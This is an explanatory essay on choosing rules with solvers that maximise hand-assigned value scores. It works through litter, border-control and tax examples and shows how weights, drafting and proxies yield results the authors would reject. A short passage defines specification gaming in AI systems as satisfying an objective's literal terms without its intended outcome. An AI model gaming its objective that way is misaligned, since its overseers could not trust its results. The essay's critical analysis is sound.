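# What goes wrong when a solver chooses rules by maximising hand-assigned value scores

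## How does a list of value scores become a problem for a solver?

Value-aligned norm selection is a way of choosing rules by calculation. Someone lists rules that a society, an organisation or a computer system might adopt, and scores each rule on how far it serves each of several values, such as safety or fairness. A computer program then searches for the combination of rules with the highest total score. The method comes from research on multi-agent systems, where many programs, or programs and people, act in a shared environment and need common rules to avoid interfering with each other. Its developers have also offered it to human legislators.

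The solver finds the highest total score, even when the total is high for reasons that the people who assigned the scores would immediately reject. Understanding how this can happen requires some knowledge of how the solver works, which is simple enough to work through by hand.

A *norm* is a rule that obliges, permits or prohibits an action, and a *norm system* is a set of norms chosen to be in force together. A *promotion score* is a number, usually from -1 to 1, for how far a norm promotes or demotes a value. A *weight* is a number for how much that value counts in the total score, and the *objective* is the formula for that total. A *constraint* is a condition that every admissible answer must meet, and a *solver* is a program that searches for the admissible answer with the best objective. Norm selection runs on general-purpose commercial solvers, such as CPLEX and Gurobi, which contain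 nothing about ethics.

### From arguments to numbers

The terms "promoting" and "demoting" values come from research on argument. In *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (2002), Bench-Capon imagined two people debating whether to raise income tax. One wants to raise it to promote social equality, and the other objects that enterprise deserves its reward. Each can accept that the other's argument is sound and still keep their position, because they rank the two values differently. Bench-Capon's formal model labels each argument with the value it promotes. An attack on an argument fails if the audience ranks that argument's value above the attacking argument's value. In *Value-based Argumentation*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon trace the idea to the legal philosopher Chaïm Perelman, who held that whether an argument is acceptable depends partly on its audience.

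This model ranks values but does no arithmetic with them, so it gives no figure for how much equality would make up for a given loss of enterprise. *Automating decision making to help establish norm-based regulations* (Lopez-Sanchez, Serramia and colleagues, 2017) introduced the arithmetic by turning a ranking of values into numbers and adding them up. In its program, a norm either supported a value or did not. A year later, *Moral Values in Norm Decision Making* (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2018) replaced the yes-or-no with a score from -1, for a norm that totally demotes a value, to 1, for a norm that totally promotes it. Both programs also rewarded covering more of the proposed norms and subtracted the cost of putting norms into force.

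### The 2023 program

*Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms* (Serramia, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest statement of the method, dropping cost and coverage and keeping only the values. The procedure starts with actions, one step before norms. For each value, the decision maker gives every action two numbers between -1 and 1, one for how praiseworthy it is to do the action and one for how praiseworthy it is to skip it. Negative numbers mean blame. For the same value, doing and skipping an action cannot both be praiseworthy or both be blameworthy.

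A formula, the promotion function, turns each pair of numbers into a promotion score:

- For a norm that obliges the action, the score is (do − skip) / 2.
- For a norm that prohibits it, the score is the same number with the sign reversed.
- For a norm that permits it, the score is a fraction of the obligation's score. The decision maker sets the fraction, anywhere from 0 to 1.

For the weights, the decision maker supplies only a ranking of the values, with ties allowed, and a rule converts it into numbers. The lowest rank weighs 1, and each higher rank weighs one more than all the ranks below it combined, so the weights double at each step (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on). With ten ranks, the top one weighs 2⁹, or 512, and the other nine total 511.

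A ranking doesn't require weights this steep. Someone who ranks safety first among ten values hasn't said that it is 512 times as important as the last. Serramia and colleagues present the rule as an example. They require only that a weight rule give tied values the same weight and preferred values more, so weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 would also qualify.

The objective multiplies each promotion score by the weight of its value and adds everything up:

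total = sum, over every norm in the set and every value, of (promotion score × weight)

To hand this to a solver, the program gives each candidate norm a variable *x* that equals 1 if the norm is in the set and 0 if it is not, which makes the problem a *binary integer program*. For every pair of norms that somebody has marked as conflicting, the two variables may add up to at most 1, so the set can include at most one of them. The same constraint applies to every pair marked as redundant, meaning a norm and a more general norm that already covers it. A set that meets all these constraints is a *sound norm system*. A sound system can still contain norms that conflict badly in practice if nobody has marked them as conflicting.

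### The litter example, by hand

Serramia and colleagues illustrate the program with a small game in which agents walk from one place to another and sometimes find litter in the way. The two values are civility and timeliness. Civility ranks higher, so it has a weight of 2 and timeliness has a weight of 1. The candidate norms are a duty to clear litter that blocks one's way, a duty to clear all the litter one can see, and a permission to kick litter aside.

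For example, the duty to clear litter in one's way gets a promotion score for each value. For civility, clearing the litter is worth 0.8 and skipping it is worth 0, since the litter is not the agent's own, so the score is (0.8 − 0) / 2 = 0.4. For timeliness, clearing is worth −0.5 because it takes time, and skipping is worth 0.5, so the score is (−0.5 − 0.5) / 2 = −0.5. The other two norms are scored the same way, with the permission fraction set to 1.

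| Norm | Civility (weight 2) | Timeliness (weight 1) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to clear litter in one's way | 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 | -0.5 | 0.3 |
| Duty to clear all litter in sight | 0.5 × 2 = 1 | -1 | 0 |
| Permission to kick litter aside | -1 × 2 = -2 | 1 | -1 |

Each of the three norms conflicts or overlaps with the other two, so at most one can be in force. The solver returns the duty to clear litter in one's way, which has a value score of 0.3.

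This is one of the few examples that gives every number, so we can check how the result depends on the weights. Suppose timeliness stays at 1 and the weight of civility varies. Below 1, the permission to kick wins. Between 1 and 1.25, all three totals are negative, so the best set is the empty one. Between 1.25 and 5, the modest duty wins, and above 5, the sweeping duty to clear everything in sight wins. "Civility matters more than timeliness" is compatible with the last three of these four outcomes. The doubling rule selects the modest duty by setting the weight of civility at exactly 2.

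The rule also lets irrelevant values change the solver's choice. Suppose the decision maker adds privacy and thrift, ranking them between civility and timeliness. None of the three norms affects either value, so all the new promotion scores are 0. But civility now has three ranks beneath it, which raises its weight to 8. The modest duty now totals 2.7 and the sweeping duty totals 3, so the solver switches to the sweeping duty even though the decision maker's views on litter, civility and punctuality haven't changed.

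### Norms as constraints, values as objectives

The program separates hard conditions from a quantity to maximise, a division that Sileno and Zurek (2026) propose in *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs* as a general model for governing artificial systems. In their model, an agent either complies with a norm or does not, as with a constraint, but it can promote a value to different degrees, as with an objective. The agent looks for the best-valued action among those its norms allow. If there are several values, they have to be combined, and Sileno and Zurek describe a weighted sum as one common way to do this.

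Norm selection sits one level above this. The solver chooses the norms that would bind an agent's conduct, and its constraints concern only whether those norms fit together. As Sileno and Zurek observe, norms may rule out high-value conduct and may fail to promote the values they exist to promote, so somebody has to evaluate the norms themselves. Choosing norms by value scores attempts that evaluation with an objective function. But the solver will drop any norm whenever the total score is higher without it, unless the person setting up the problem fixes that norm in place, which Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues suggest as an option for norms already in force.

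### Where the scores come from

In the 2018 program, the decision maker directly assigns a number, such as 0.7, to how well each norm supports each value. In the 2023 program, the decision maker judges actions instead, and a formula derives the norm's score. A different line of work judges outcomes. Sierra, Osman and colleagues (2021), in *Value alignment*, object that the 2018 approach takes the degree to which a norm supports a value as given, without explaining how anyone would arrive at it. They treat a value as a preference between states of the world. Someone who values equal pay for men and women, for instance, prefers a state where it holds to one where it does not, and a number between -1 and 1 expresses how strong that preference is.

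A norm changes which states follow from which actions. For example, under a 20% income tax, receiving a salary leads to a different bank balance. To score a norm, the method puts it in force in a model of the world and samples random paths through the model. The norm's score is how much better or worse each new state is than the one before it, judged by the value and averaged over all the steps in those paths.

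A score of 0.7 for "this tax promotes equality" is easier to defend if it summarises a thousand simulated runs than if someone assigned it by judgement. But the simulated score still depends on human judgement, both in the preferences between states and in the model of the world that generates the paths, which has to be roughly right about how people respond to the norm. The basic formula also gives every path and every step equal weight, though Sierra and colleagues acknowledge that some events are likelier than others and that distant states may matter more than near ones. A simulated score can therefore be wrong because someone misdescribed the world, and that mistake takes longer to find than a misjudged norm behind a hand-assigned score.

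### How large a problem can a solver handle?

Finding the best norm system is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the problem. To prove that it is NP-hard, we can draw each norm as a dot, join conflicting norms with lines, and give every norm the same score. The best norm system is then the largest set of dots with no line between any two of them, and finding that set is a well-known NP-hard problem.

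In practice, solvers can handle these problems. In 2018 Serramia and colleagues ran 27,000 artificial problems on an ordinary desktop processor, at first without values. The hardest settings took on average at most 1.6 seconds for 500 norms, 7 seconds for 1,000 and 280 seconds for 5,000. Adding values made little difference to the solving time. At 5,000 norms the median was 199 seconds without values and 191 to 227 seconds with them, depending on how the support for values was spread over the norms.

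Those figures are somewhat optimistic. In a doctoral thesis on the same problem, *Value-aligned norm selection*, Serramia Amoros (2021) found that the pattern of conflicts matters as much as the number of norms. Easy problems with 5,000 norms took under ten seconds. In a harder family, where about a quarter of all pairs of norms were related and half of those relations were conflicts, problems with more than 3,000 norms exceeded the one-hour limit. That is still good enough for most purposes, since few legislatures consider 3,000 candidate rules at once.

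Serramia and colleagues argue in their 2018 paper that their program could help decide which proposals to approve on Parlement et Citoyens, a French website through which citizens take part in drafting laws. By November 2017, the site had completed 11 consultations and gathered 1,411 proposed articles. They say the program could weed out duplicates and conflicts while respecting a budget and the society's priorities. If solving time is the only concern, they are clearly right that it could help.

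The labour is in preparing the input. Scoring 1,411 proposals against even ten values takes 14,110 numbers, and marking the conflicts means checking up to 994,755 pairs, or fewer if each consultation is treated separately. The speed tests avoided this work because a computer generated the norms and their relations at random, and the runs with values set every supporting score to 1. The tests show that a solver can process the input, but I think the more pressing question is whether anyone can produce input good enough to be useful.

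### When the best answer is the wrong one

If the people who commissioned the exercise dislike the solver's result, there are at least three possible explanations, and they call for different repairs.

The solver may have a bug and return an answer that breaks a constraint or has a lower total than another admissible answer. Anyone with the inputs can detect a broken constraint by substituting the answer into the constraints, and can show that an answer isn't optimal by finding an admissible one with a higher total.

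The specification may also be wrong even when the arithmetic is right. A *specification exploit* is an answer that scores well on the written objective for a reason its authors would reject. The term does not imply intent, since a solver has none. In the litter game, suppose someone adds an irrelevant value between civility and timeliness, so that civility weighs 4. The modest duty now totals 1.1 and the sweeping duty 1. If nobody has marked the two duties as redundant, the solver returns both for a total of 2.1, counting the litter in the agent's path twice. Every step of the calculation is correct, but no author who saw where the extra points came from would defend them.

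Research on AI systems uses similar definitions, usually under the name *specification gaming*. *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026) reports the standard definition, from Krakovna and colleagues, as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. To measure it, *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) counts an action if developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly on the evaluation function. Both conditions are needed, because an unintended action with a poor score is just a failure.

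Nearly every written objective differs somewhere from what its authors want. The difference allows an exploit only if optimising the written objective can select something that violates the intended requirements. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes this point about AI systems in general. It also warns against automatically blaming the objective for a bad result, because faulty execution may be the cause instead.

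The remaining possibility is that nothing went wrong and people simply disagree. If a commuter ranks timeliness above civility, the litter program gives a different answer, the permission to kick, with a total of 1. A neighbour may find that answer appalling, but it follows from the commuter's priorities. Atkinson and Bench-Capon quote Perelman, who held that people who oppose each other over a decision need not have made any error of logic. They may differ over the ends, or over what a value means. Merging everyone's priorities into one ranking does not remove the disagreement. In *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024) merged differing value systems under ethical principles ranging from the greatest total benefit to the greatest fairness, and different principles produced different consensus systems.

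The test for an exploit is to show the people who assigned the scores both the answer and the reason it won, and ask whether they stand by the reason. This often settles the matter, but the litter example is harder. Its answer is a duty to clear litter, but in the 2021 thesis Serramia Amoros wrote of picking up litter in the street that "we would hardly expect it to be compulsory". Like giving to charity, it is good to do and not especially bad to skip. Philosophers call such acts supererogatory. The 2023 formula averages praise for doing an act with blame for skipping it, so enough of one can make up for a lack of the other, and a duty never scores below a permission for an act that is good to do. The thesis's formula instead shrinks the score of a duty towards 0 when skipping the act is blameless. When that formula is applied to the 2023 judgements, the duty to clear litter in one's way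 falls from 0.3 to -0.5. No candidate norm then has a positive total, so the best answer is no norm at all. The scores can't settle whether the published duty is an exploit or whether the researchers came to think a duty was acceptable in a toy example, but asking the researchers could.

### The case for writing the scores down

That last comparison also shows an advantage of explicit scores. An outsider can take two documents from the same research group, put the inputs of one through the formula of the other, and find the single assumption the answer depends on. Very little of the reasoning behind ordinary rule-making can be checked this way. Legislators may well have ethics in mind, as Serramia and colleagues say, but they only sometimes consider moral values explicitly. A critic can point to a weight in a scored program, but has nothing to point to when they suspect that a committee put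 convenience ahead of safety.

Explicit scores are also easy to contest. Someone who thinks 0.4 is too low for the civility of clearing litter can put in 0.6 and see whether anything changes. Serramia Amoros made this kind of change to the ranking of values, in a version of the litter game where agents may also carry litter to a bin, or throw it aside after checking that nobody will be hit. When civility ranked first, the solver prohibited throwing litter aside and permitted binning it. When timeliness ranked first, it made throwing litter aside compulsory. When the two values tied, it permitted throwing after a safety check. A decision maker would learn more about the effects of the ranking from three runs like these than from a long discussion of civility. The 2023 paper proposes software that explains why a norm was not selected and which changes to the scores or priorities would have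 led to its selection.

Being able to read each score helps less as the list grows. Any reader can audit the scores for three norms and two values. With 14,110 scores, each number is still legible, but hardly anyone will read them all, and fewer will foresee how they combine.

Serramia and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They call the approach inherently utilitarian and concede that it may be impossible to quantify how good a norm is for a value. They assume that the society's value system is already known, although eliciting one remains an open problem. They also assume a fixed list of candidate norms, so the program cannot propose a better rule from outside the list. Where norms emerge by custom and no designer is in control, it can only measure how well those norms fit the values.

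The thesis adds that, because the objective is a sum, many mediocre norms can outweigh one excellent norm. If eleven mediocre norms worth 0.1 each conflict with a single excellent norm worth 1, the solver discards the excellent one because the others total 1.1. Serramia Amoros regarded this as undesirable and wanted a method in which one excellent norm would always prevail over any number of mediocre ones. A weighted sum does not guarantee this, however carefully its designers rank their values.

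## Can the best-scoring rules contradict the stated priorities?

The best-scoring rules can contradict the stated priorities, and the researchers who developed norm selection published an example. In it, a country that values free movement and safety has to decide what to require of people crossing its border at an airport. One candidate norm allows everyone to cross without doing anything further. All the others are duties that serve safety, such as showing a passport.

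Serramia and colleagues introduced the example in 2018 with five norms. In 2020, Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar expanded it to seven and changed which norms conflict (*A Qualitative Approach to Composing Value-Aligned Norm Systems*).

| Candidate norm | Value it serves | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone may cross freely | Free movement | yes | yes |
| Everyone must show an identity document | Safety | no | yes |
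| Everyone must register or show a passport | Safety | yes | yes |
| Everyone must pass a security check | Safety | no | yes |
| Everyone must fill in a form | Safety | yes | yes |
| Locals must fill in the form | Safety | yes | yes |
| Visitors must fill in the form | Safety | yes | yes |

Both papers adopt the principle that a norm system is better the more preferred the values it promotes. With so few norms, we can check by hand whether the arithmetic is consistent with it.

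### Three duties outscore one freedom

In 2020, Serramia and colleagues applied their older scoring method to the seven norms, with free movement ranked above safety. Safety has a weight of 1 and free movement has a weight of 2, and each norm scores the weight of the value it promotes. Free crossing scores 2 and conflicts with every duty. Three of the duties, showing a passport, passing a security check and filling in a form, are compatible and score 1 each, for a total of 3. The solver would return these three duties, although the country ranked free movement first.

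This is a specification exploit by the researchers' own account, since they reject the three duties as contrary to the preferences they had specified. They attribute the result to a bias towards values that many norms support. They worked the case out on paper to motivate a new method, so it shows that the old method can produce such a result, but not how often it does.

The 2018 paper proves that replacing a norm in a set with one that supports more preferred values raises the set's score. This doesn't rule out contradictions with the stated priorities, because a swap keeps the number of norms the same, and the contradictions arise when the solver compares a large set with a small one.

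The 2020 account also simplifies the older method by using the whole numbers 1 and 2 as weights. To avoid ties, the 2018 program draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each value, then adds the weights of the values immediately beneath it to get that value's weight. Three duties then outscore free crossing whenever the number drawn for free movement is less than twice the number drawn for safety. If the draws are uniform, this happens three times in four, so two runs with identical priorities could give opposite answers.

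Leaving out demotion, the other simplification, can reverse the result. In the 2018 version, free crossing scores −1 for safety, and every duty scores −1 for free movement. With a weight of 2 for free movement and 1 for safety, free crossing totals 2 − 1 = 1 and each duty totals 1 − 2 = −1, so free crossing alone has the highest score.

So the flaw appears only when the lower-ranked norms do little harm to the top value. Suppose free crossing scores 2 and each duty demotes free movement by *d*. Three duties total 3 − 6*d*, which beats 2 only if *d* is below 1/6. This threshold rises with the number of duties, so thirty duties win whenever *d* is below about 0.47. Once *d* reaches 0.5, no number of duties is enough. A low *d* may seem odd at a border, where the duties conflict with free crossing because they get in its way. Elsewhere, norms can conflict because they need the same building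 or the same hour, and then the lower-ranked norms may do no harm to the top value.

Serramia et al. double the weights at each rank in their 2023 program, but this doesn't remove the flaw. With two values, the weights are still 2 and 1. With ten, the top value's weight of 512 exceeds the other nine combined, but this only guarantees that a norm that fully promotes the top value will outscore any single norm that promotes only lower-ranked values. A norm that fully promotes the second-ranked value scores 256, so three of them score 768, more than one norm that fully promotes the top value. At the third rank it takes five norms (5 × 128 = 640), and at the bottom it takes 513.

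### The count depends on the drafting

These totals can change without any new safety measure, because they depend on how the drafters divide duties into norms. Suppose they had combined the passport, the security check and the form into one norm, "complete the border formalities". Travellers would have the same three duties, but the norm would score only 1, and free crossing would win by 2 to 1.

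Splitting a value has a similar effect. Under the doubling rule, a value's weight depends on how many ranks are below it, but not on how many values share each rank. Suppose someone replaces safety with three tied values: crime prevention, border security and public health. Each weighs 1, and free movement still weighs 2. A single duty that promotes all three now scores 3 and beats free crossing.

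Decision analysts have found a human version of this, called splitting bias. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt, in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement* (1988), asked people to weight objectives presented in more or less detail. People gave an objective more total weight when it was split into parts than when it appeared whole. This happened with every weighting method in the study, though more strongly with some than with others.

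In that experiment, people's judgements were inconsistent, and an analyst can check for this by asking the same question at a different level of detail. In norm selection, adding the scores produces the bias even if every judgement is sound. It also makes it easy for anyone to get a particular result by submitting their proposal in several pieces.

### A conflict nobody marked

The answer published in 2018 contradicts itself instead. Serramia and colleagues report that, with free movement ranked first, the solver found two equally good norm systems. Both let everyone cross freely, but one also has a form for locals and the other a form for visitors. The paper describes free crossing as crossing without any additional action, which rules out a form.

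The constraints allow this because the researchers marked free crossing as conflicting with a form for everyone, but not with a form for locals or a form for visitors. They left these two pairs unmarked even though they are specialists, wrote the example themselves, and had only ten pairs to check among its five norms. In 2020 they marked free crossing as conflicting with every duty, reasoning that a border can't offer free crossing while demanding something of those who cross.

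Automatically discovering relations between norms might fill such gaps, and the 2018 paper lists it as future work. One simple rule is that whatever conflicts with a general norm also conflicts with its special cases. This rule would have caught both missing pairs here, but it can also forbid sensible combinations, so someone would still have to check each pair. For example, a norm that exempts locals from the form conflicts with requiring the form from everyone, so the rule would also forbid combining it with a form only for visitors, although the two are compatible.

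The missing constraint alone cannot explain the result, because a solver adds a form to free crossing only if the form raises the total score. If the form's harm to free movement counted in full, the form would have a negative total and the solver would leave it out, even if nobody had marked the conflict. The 2018 paper does assign that harm a score of -1, so its published answer is hard to explain.

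### A constant with the wrong sign

The following check is the present author's own calculation and appears in none of the papers.

The 2018 program divides value support by a constant, the sum of the value totals of all the candidate norms, to put it on the same scale as cost and representation (the program's score for covering the proposed norms). In the border example, cost and representation have a weight of 0, so only value support counts, and dividing it by a constant should not affect the result.

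If both random draws are 1, the weights are again 2 and 1. Free crossing totals 1 and each of the four duties totals −1, so the constant is 1 − 4 = −3. Dividing by this negative constant reverses the order of the scores, so the program maximises its objective by choosing the set with the worst value support.

| Set of norms | Objective as printed | Without the constant | Promotions only, with the constant |
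|---|---|---|---|
| Free crossing alone | -0.33 | **1** | 0.33 |
| Free crossing and a form for locals | 0 | 0 | **0.5** |
| Passport registration and a form for locals | **0.67** | -2 | 0.33 |

A form for visitors gives the same results as a form for locals. The constant is always -3 times the random draw for free movement. That draw is positive, so other random draws change the constant's size but always leave it negative.

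As printed, the objective selects passport registration for everyone plus a form for one group, even though the country put free movement first. Without the constant, it selects free crossing alone. The published answer scores highest only in the last column, which leaves out the demotions. The paper's diagram of the example also omits them, "for simplicity", so the researchers may have run the solver on the simpler data.

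The constant works when every norm has a positive total, because the sum is then an upper limit on what any set could score. Once some totals are negative, the constant depends on which unpopular norms people proposed. With free crossing and one duty on the list, it is 0 and the objective is undefined. With two duties, it is -1. On a public consultation site, one more unpopular proposal could reverse the solver's choice among all the others. The speed tests in the same paper could not have exposed this problem, because they set every supporting score to 1.

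The later programs have no such constant. In the thesis, Serramia Amoros also adds a constraint that excludes any norm whose total is zero or negative. That constraint would not have fixed the 2018 program, because it would have removed the four duties and the reversed objective would then have excluded free crossing too, leaving the border with no norms.

### Ties between very different rules

A correct objective can still leave an important choice open. If the country ranks safety first in the 2020 version, the best sets contain three duties: a travel document, the security check and the form. The document can be an identity document or a passport, and the form can apply to everyone, to locals or to foreigners, so six sets have the same score. Serramia and colleagues name two of them, both with a form for everyone.

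In the other four, only one group has to fill in the form. Some people would call a form for only foreigners discriminatory, and others would welcome it because it burdens everyone else less. Neither view affects the score, because free movement and safety are the only values on the list. The solver returns whichever of the six it finds first, unless somebody asks it to list the ties.

The 2018 program included a representation score that could break this tie, because it counts the narrower norms that a general norm covers. A form for everyone might score 3, for itself and the two narrower forms, while a form for foreigners scores 1. Even a small weight on representation would then leave only the two sets named in the 2020 paper. But the program requires only that a general norm score at least as high as a narrower one, so a decision maker who gave both a score of 1 would still have six tied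 sets. The random draws can't break the tie either, because they separate one value from another and all six sets promote the same value.

### The lexicographic repair

Serramia and colleagues replaced the weighted sum with a *lexicographic order* to stop large numbers of lower-ranked norms from outweighing higher-ranked ones. In this order, a lower priority counts only when options tie on all the higher ones, just as the second letter of a word affects its place in a dictionary only when the first letters are the same.

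The decision maker no longer gives any promotion scores and says only whether each norm promotes each value. The researchers argue that people find such numbers hard to supply, and that turning qualitative judgements into numbers invites errors and bias. The method then works in two steps:

1. It ranks the norms by the values they promote, comparing the most preferred values first. With free movement on top, free crossing takes the first rank and the six duties share the second.
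2. It describes every set of norms by how many it contains from each rank, and compares these counts from the top down. Free crossing alone is (1, 0) and the three duties are (0, 3). The first number settles the matter, so free crossing wins.

Comparing every possible set this way soon becomes impractical. Seven norms already have 128 subsets, and each further norm doubles the number. The paper therefore converts the order back into weights that an ordinary solver can handle. Each norm in the lowest rank weighs 1. A norm in any higher rank weighs one more than *all the norms in all the ranks below it* put together. The six duties total 6, so free crossing weighs 7, and the solver maximises

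7*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ + *x*₄ + *x*₅ + *x*₆ + *x*₇

where *x*₁ stands for free crossing and the other variables for the duties. Free crossing now scores 7 against 3 for the best set of compatible duties.

These weights always reproduce the lexicographic order. At the highest rank where two sets contain different numbers of norms, one set has at least one extra norm. That norm is worth one more than all the lower-ranked norms combined, so the set's total is higher by at least 1, even if it contains no lower-ranked norms and the other set contains all of them.

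The 2023 doubling rule applies the same idea to values rather than norms, so several norms can each add the weight of the same lower value and together match or exceed the weight of a higher one. The 2020 rule counts norms, so no number of lower norms can outweigh a higher one.

Large weights can make a solver stop before it finds the best answer. With fifty norms at each of three ranks, the weights are 1, 51 and 2,601. By default, commercial solvers usually stop once their answer is provably within about 0.01% of the best possible total. If the best answer has twenty norms from each rank, it totals 53,060, and 0.01% of that is about 5. The solver could therefore stop with five bottom-rank norms missing. The decision maker can avoid this by tightening the 0.01% tolerance, or by solving one rank at a time and fixing each result before moving to the next.

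### What the repair costs

The repair makes a single norm for the top value outweigh any number of norms for lower-ranked values. In the border example, it abolishes the identity check, the passport check, the security check and the customs form. The researchers present this as the correct answer for a country that ranks free movement first. I suspect many people who would rank it first in a survey would be alarmed to see an airport run this way.

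The 2020 method also records only whether a norm promotes the top value, not how much. A norm that shortens a queue by a minute would rank as high as one that opens the border, and it would be chosen over every safety duty it conflicted with. The method cannot record demotion either, which the paper leaves to future work. The thesis later adds labels for different degrees of promotion and demotion, but its final step still compares sets lexicographically.

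The number of norms also affects the result when norms have equal rank. If the country values free movement and safety equally, all seven norms fall into one rank, and a set's score is the number of norms in it. Three duties score 3, while free crossing scores 1. The country gets the full set of checks, despite saying it was indifferent between the two values, because six of the seven candidates were safety norms.

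The version in the thesis shows how much this depends on the list of norms. It has four norms, two for each value: a permission to cross freely, a ban on scanning baggage, a duty to show a passport and a duty to have baggage scanned. When the values are equal, four different answers tie, including free crossing with scanned baggage. When free movement comes first, the lexicographic method selects free crossing and the ban on scanning. The old weights of 2 and 1 would select the same pair, which scores 4 points against 2 for the two safety duties. The counting flaw doesn't show on a balanced list like this one, so a designer who tested only such examples would miss it.

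The repair can even work against the top value. Suppose free movement ranks above thrift, and ten norms each promote free movement alone. An eleventh norm promotes both values and conflicts with all ten. The method ranks it above the others because it promotes one more value, so it gets a weight of 11 and beats the ten norms by 11 to 10. The country ends up with one norm promoting its most important value instead of ten, because the eleventh also promotes thrift. With weights of 2 for free movement and 1 for thrift, the ten norms would have won by 20 to 3.

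The 2020 paper rules this case out by requiring that conflicting norms never promote the same value. That requirement is hard to defend, since two screening procedures can be incompatible and still both promote safety. Serramia Amoros defines promotion without this requirement in the thesis, so the case can arise there.

### How much of each value is at stake?

Whether three duties should beat free crossing depends on what the country meant by ranking free movement first, and the same ranking fits two meanings. If it meant that any gain in free movement, however small, is worth any loss of safety, the lexicographic answer is right. If it meant that free movement counts for more when the gains are of similar size, three substantial gains in safety could reasonably win, and the 2020 paper's complaint about the old method is much weaker.

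Decision analysts would object to asking for the ranking at all. In *Value-Focused Thinking* (1992), Keeney calls it a common mistake to ask which of two objectives is more important without saying how much of each is at stake. In one of his examples, nobody can sensibly say whether cost or clean air matters more before knowing how much the air would improve and at what cost. In a weighted sum, a weight has meaning only relative to the range of outcomes its scale covers. If someone rescales the scores to fit a narrower range, the weight should shrink too.

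People tend not to make this adjustment unprompted. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) compared several ways of obtaining weights. The weights responded least to the range when people rated importance directly, and most when they made explicit trade-offs between outcomes. Norm selection starts from a ranking of values that doesn't include outcomes.

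In the 2018 version of the border example, a form for visitors scores −1 for free movement, which means it totally demotes that value, and closing the airport could score no lower. Suppose instead that each duty delays travellers by only a few minutes, so someone scores it −0.05 for free movement and scores free crossing +0.05. The safety scores stay at 1 and −1, and free movement still weighs twice as much as safety. Free crossing now totals 0.1 − 1 = −0.9, and each duty totals −0.1 + 1 = 0.9. In the seven-norm version, the solver would choose three duties for a total of 2.7. The country's ranking hasn't changed, and someone who sincerely puts free movement first could accept the result, because only a few minutes were at stake.

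The same problem affects the weights on whole criteria. In some of their 2018 speed tests, Serramia and colleagues gave representation, cost and value support a third each, to treat them as equally important. But the constant for value support is a sum over all the candidate norms, including those that can never be in force together. If conflicts keep every admissible set below 20% of that constant, while costs can range from nothing to the whole budget, cost would have five times as much influence on the result as value support, and the equal weights would hide a strong preference for cheap rules.

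Analysts deal with this by asking about swings, the changes from the worst to the best outcome that the available options could produce for each value. They ask which swing the decision maker would prefer, and by how much. At the border, the question would be whether saving every traveller ten minutes is worth more than the safety the checks would add. A weighted sum can use the answer directly, but the lexicographic version can't because it has no input for either the ten minutes or the size of the risk.

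## What happens when a value is scored through a proxy?

One way to include ten minutes of queueing in the calculation is to score norms by their measured results instead of judging them directly. Nobody can measure fairness or equality directly, so someone has to pick a *proxy*, a measurable quantity used in place of the value, and write a formula that turns it into a score. *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems* (Montes and Sierra, 2022) uses this approach and extends the simulations of Sierra and colleagues from scoring given norms to searching for the best ones.

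The paper tests the method on a small imaginary tax system. This is a good test of proxies because the paper includes the winning rules, each winner's score on the value it was not chosen for, and pictures showing everyone's final wealth.

### Two hundred taxpayers

The simulation has 200 agents, who start with random amounts of wealth between 0 and 100 units. Ten of them are evaders and try to skip their taxes at every step. The other 190 always pay. The program ranks everyone by wealth and divides them into five groups of 40, and four norms then govern each step:

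- The tax norm sets the fraction of their wealth that members of each group pay into a common fund.
- The payout norm sets the share of the fund that each group gets back, after the fund has grown by 5%. Members of a group split their share equally, and evaders get theirs too.
- The detection norm sets the chance of catching an evader, up to 50%.
- The fine norm sets what a caught evader pays on top of the tax. The total can't exceed what the evader owns.

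The first two norms take five numbers each and the others take one each, so a complete tax system is a list of twelve numbers. Montes and Sierra could score a list only by running the simulation, so they couldn't use an ordinary integer-programming solver. They used a genetic algorithm, which starts with 100 random tax systems, blends the numbers of high-scoring pairs to make new candidates, and keeps the best five for the next round. Each score is an average over 500 simulated runs of ten steps.

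The search stops when a candidate scores above 0.9 or progress stalls. An "optimum" is therefore the best system the search has found by then, and other systems may score as well or better.

### What the formulas count

Montes and Sierra wrote one formula for each of two values:

equality = 1 − 2 × Gini index

fairness = 2 × (share of evaders in the poorest group) − 1

The Gini index is a standard measure of inequality. It takes the average gap in wealth between two people and divides it by twice the average wealth, so it is 0 when everyone has the same and close to 1 when one person has everything. Fairness here means that people shouldn't profit from evading tax. It scores 1 if all ten evaders finish in the poorest fifth and −1 if none do. With no norms in force, equality scores 0.34, and fairness scores −0.59 because about a fifth of the evaders are in the poorest fifth by chance.

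Both formulas are reasonable first attempts, but they leave things out. Because the Gini index divides by average wealth, it doesn't measure how rich or poor the society is. Four people with 10, 20, 30 and 40 units get an equality score of 0.5, the same as four people with 1, 2, 3 and 4, while four people with 1 unit each get a perfect score.

This gap matters only a little in the simulation, because the fund always grows and all of it goes back to the agents, so total wealth never falls. Taxing everyone at 27% for ten steps would raise total wealth by about 14%, while taxing everyone at 100% would raise it by 63%, but the equality formula ignores the difference. In a model where high taxes discouraged work, a tax system could get a perfect equality score by making everyone equally poor.

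The fairness formula counts only the evaders in the poorest group, so an evader in the second-poorest group lowers the score by the same amount as an evader who is the richest person in the society. The formula also depends only on wealth rank, so if everyone has nearly the same wealth, an evader who is a fraction of a unit poorer than the others can count as punished.

Both formulas score only the final state, so ten steps of hardship don't lower the score if the last one ends well. *Measuring Value Alignment* (Barez and Torr, 2023) instead averages the changes along the way, as Sierra and colleagues did, but that average doesn't measure how good the states themselves are. In the paper's example of a self-driving car, a norm to always drive slowly scores 0 for safety because the car starts safe and stays safe, but a car that started as a wreck and remained one would also score 0. The slow-driving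 norm's score is still higher than the roughly −0.22 for a norm that allows fast driving.

### Equality, with rich evaders

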